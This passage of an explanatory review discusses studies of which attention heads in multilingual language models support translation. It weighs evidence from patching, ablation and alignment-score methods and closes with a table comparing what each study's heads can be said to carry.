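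The comparison with copying fits the dual-route account quite well. A model that has to repeat a sentence can also use its token induction heads, so it depends less on the heads that carry meaning than it does when translating. Brinton and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a head could also matter less for copying than for translation because it helps to convert one language into another.

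Their test has two limitations. First, the two source sentences differ in everything, including topic, structure and opening word, so a head that conveyed only "something about animals" could make "Le chat dort" more likely. Sentences that differ in one word, such as "The cat is sleeping" and "The dog is sleeping", would test more directly whether a head carries the meaning of that word. Second, they patch only the last position of the prompt, before the translation begins, so they could easily miss a head that retrieves "sleeping" when the model is about to write "dort".

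### The same heads in 56 directions

Brinton and colleagues tested all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. A few heads were among the top 20 for every pair, and a given head almost always pushed the same way, either toward or away from the correct translation.

This is good evidence that translation reuses the same heads across languages. It is weaker evidence that these heads output the same representation for the same meaning, since a head could output a German representation in one run and a Turkish one in another. Brinton and colleagues patch only between prompts with the same pair of languages. Patching between different language pairs, as Feucht and colleagues did with "niño", would test whether the heads share a representation across languages. If they do, moving their outputs from a German-Turkish prompt into a French-Arabic one should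 make the Arabic translation of the German sentence more likely.

Other evidence in the study supports shared features without identifying any heads. Brinton and colleagues used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. They modelled each score as a contribution from the source language plus one from the output language:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T.$$

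This explained 93% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Aya-23-8B, without a term for particular language pairs. We would expect this result if each model had one procedure per language rather than one per pair, the two possibilities Dumas and colleagues considered. But separate procedures for each pair could produce a similar result if they all worked better for languages with more training text.

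They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on text that was mostly in Xhosa, with no translations. Its BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81, close to the 24.88 it reached after training on Xhosa-English translations. A model that already knows one language can evidently improve at translation by learning more of the other. In Brinton and colleagues' smaller Aya model, training without translations recovered 73% of the improvement gained by training with them.

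### Harm to tasks in one language

For each output language, Brinton and colleagues disabled the ten heads that most favoured correct translations. BLEU fell in all eight languages, roughly twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. Feucht and colleagues did not report a layer-matched control of this kind.

They then tested the damaged models on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages. The models became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, again more so than after the random ablation. The heads therefore seem to be useful beyond translation.

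The effect was smaller on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the heads are "not completely task-agnostic". Given the smaller effect, their statement that the heads strongly affect a model's ability to write grammatically seems overstated.

The difference between the two tasks makes sense if these heads carry meaning, because a model has to use the content of a question to answer it but can often judge grammar from the forms of nearby words. It would also make sense if the heads carried instructions, because the prompt sets the task of answering a question, whereas the grammar test only compares probabilities. The source-sentence swap favours the first explanation, at least for part of what these heads do.

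The ablation method may complicate the question-answering result. Brinton and colleagues replace each head's output with its average over translation prompts. If they used the same averages for the questions, they may have added a signal to translate as well as removing the head's usual output. Lasnier and colleagues showed that such averages can make a model translate without being asked. Repeating the ablation with averages over ordinary text would avoid this problem.

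### Heads that attend to the matching word

Two further studies chose heads by where they attend. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for heads that attend to the source word that the model is currently translating. For this they used a translation score, which *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes as the accuracy of a head's strongest attention on aligned tokens:

$$\text{TS}_h = \frac{\text{output tokens for which } h \text{ attends most to the matching source token}}{\text{output tokens that have a matching source token}}.$$

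Suppose a model translates "The black cat sleeps" as "Le chat noir dort", and every word is one token. If a head attends most to "The", "cat", "cat" and "sleeps" as the model writes the four French words, it scores 0.75, because it attends to the correct word for all of them except "noir", where it should have attended to "black".

Liu and colleagues found a small set of such heads in all the models they studied, and the set stayed largely the same across language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. During training, the number of these heads grew quickly, then stabilised, then fell.

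According to a third-party summary of *Token Alignment Heads*, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source word for word when 30 token alignment heads were disabled. This resembles the half of Feucht and colleagues' double dissociation in which translation fails but copying survives. But the copying could also mean that the model had lost the instruction to translate rather than the ability to do so.

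The translating head that Olsson and colleagues found had the same kind of attention pattern, and overall it helped produce the right translation. But as in the "windowpane" example, the attention pattern doesn't show what such a head writes.

For some purposes, it is enough to know where a head attends, without knowing what it writes. *AlignAtt4LLM* describes a system that translates speech before the speaker has finished. It uses the attention of the eight heads with the best translation scores for each language pair to estimate which source words a draft translation depends on. In a diagnostic sample, 17% of the attention went to the source sentence and 81% went to other parts of the prompt. Weighting the attention by the length of the value vectors, as Feucht and colleagues did, would show how much of that 81% affects the output.

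Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used a similar score for questions about long texts. For example, they placed a fact in a long English text and asked about it in German. A "retrieval-transition head" attends most to the English token that corresponds to the German token the model is writing. They compared these heads with "retrieval heads". When the text and answer are in the same language, a retrieval head attends to the token in the text that matches the one the model is writing.

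In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest retrieval heads are concentrated in the last layers and the strongest retrieval-transition heads in the middle layers. Feucht and colleagues, using a different method, found a fairly similar difference between token copiers and concept copiers. For English, German and Swahili, the two lists shared only two of their top 15 heads. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of head have different functions. But the model has 784 heads, so two random lists of 15 would share only about 0.3 heads on average. The top-50 lists shared between 25 and 30 heads, compared with about three expected by chance, so the two abilities seem to use many of the same heads once we look beyond the strongest ones.

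The language model they used to match output tokens to source tokens also made errors. On 1,644 Chinese tokens that people had checked, its precision was 0.67, so about a third of its matches were wrong. A second model identified largely the same heads, which is reassuring unless both models make the same mistakes.

Patel and colleagues then masked the top 25 heads on tasks where the text and the answer were in the same language. On two reasoning benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 37.3 percentage points with its retrieval-transition heads masked and 19.5 with its retrieval heads masked. But masking retrieval heads did more harm in Chinese on MMLU-ProX, one of the reasoning benchmarks, where it lowered accuracy from 31.41% to 20.70%. Masking retrieval-transition heads lowered it to 24.76%.

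Retrieval-transition heads therefore matter even when the model doesn't have to change languages. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that removing token alignment heads harms translation disproportionately and has varied effects on other multilingual tasks. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because Patel and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning. The models therefore had to use earlier text repeatedly, and an early error could spoil everything after it.

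### What each method selects

Lasnier and colleagues found none of Liu and colleagues' token alignment heads on their own lists for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Translation got much worse when each group removed the heads it had found, so the lack of overlap probably isn't because one group found heads that don't matter. The more likely reason is that an averaged output can signal a task but can't identify the next word, and a head can attend to the right word without signaling the task.

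| Study | What the researchers varied or measured | What the heads can be said to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The instruction, for example by removing the output language's name, with the same word to translate | The output language or instruction, and possibly the word where its retrieval depends on the instruction |
| Lasnier and colleagues, language heads | The languages of the example answers | The output language |
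| Lasnier and colleagues, translation heads | Whether the example answers matched their sources | The instruction to write something equivalent |
| Brinton and colleagues | The source sentence, with the same examples and languages | Information about the source sentence, which could be its meaning, its topic or its first words |
| Liu and colleagues | Attention to the matching source token during translation | Something from the matching word, but the score doesn't show what |
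| Patel and colleagues | Attention to the matching token in a long text in another language | Something from the matching word, but the score doesn't show what |
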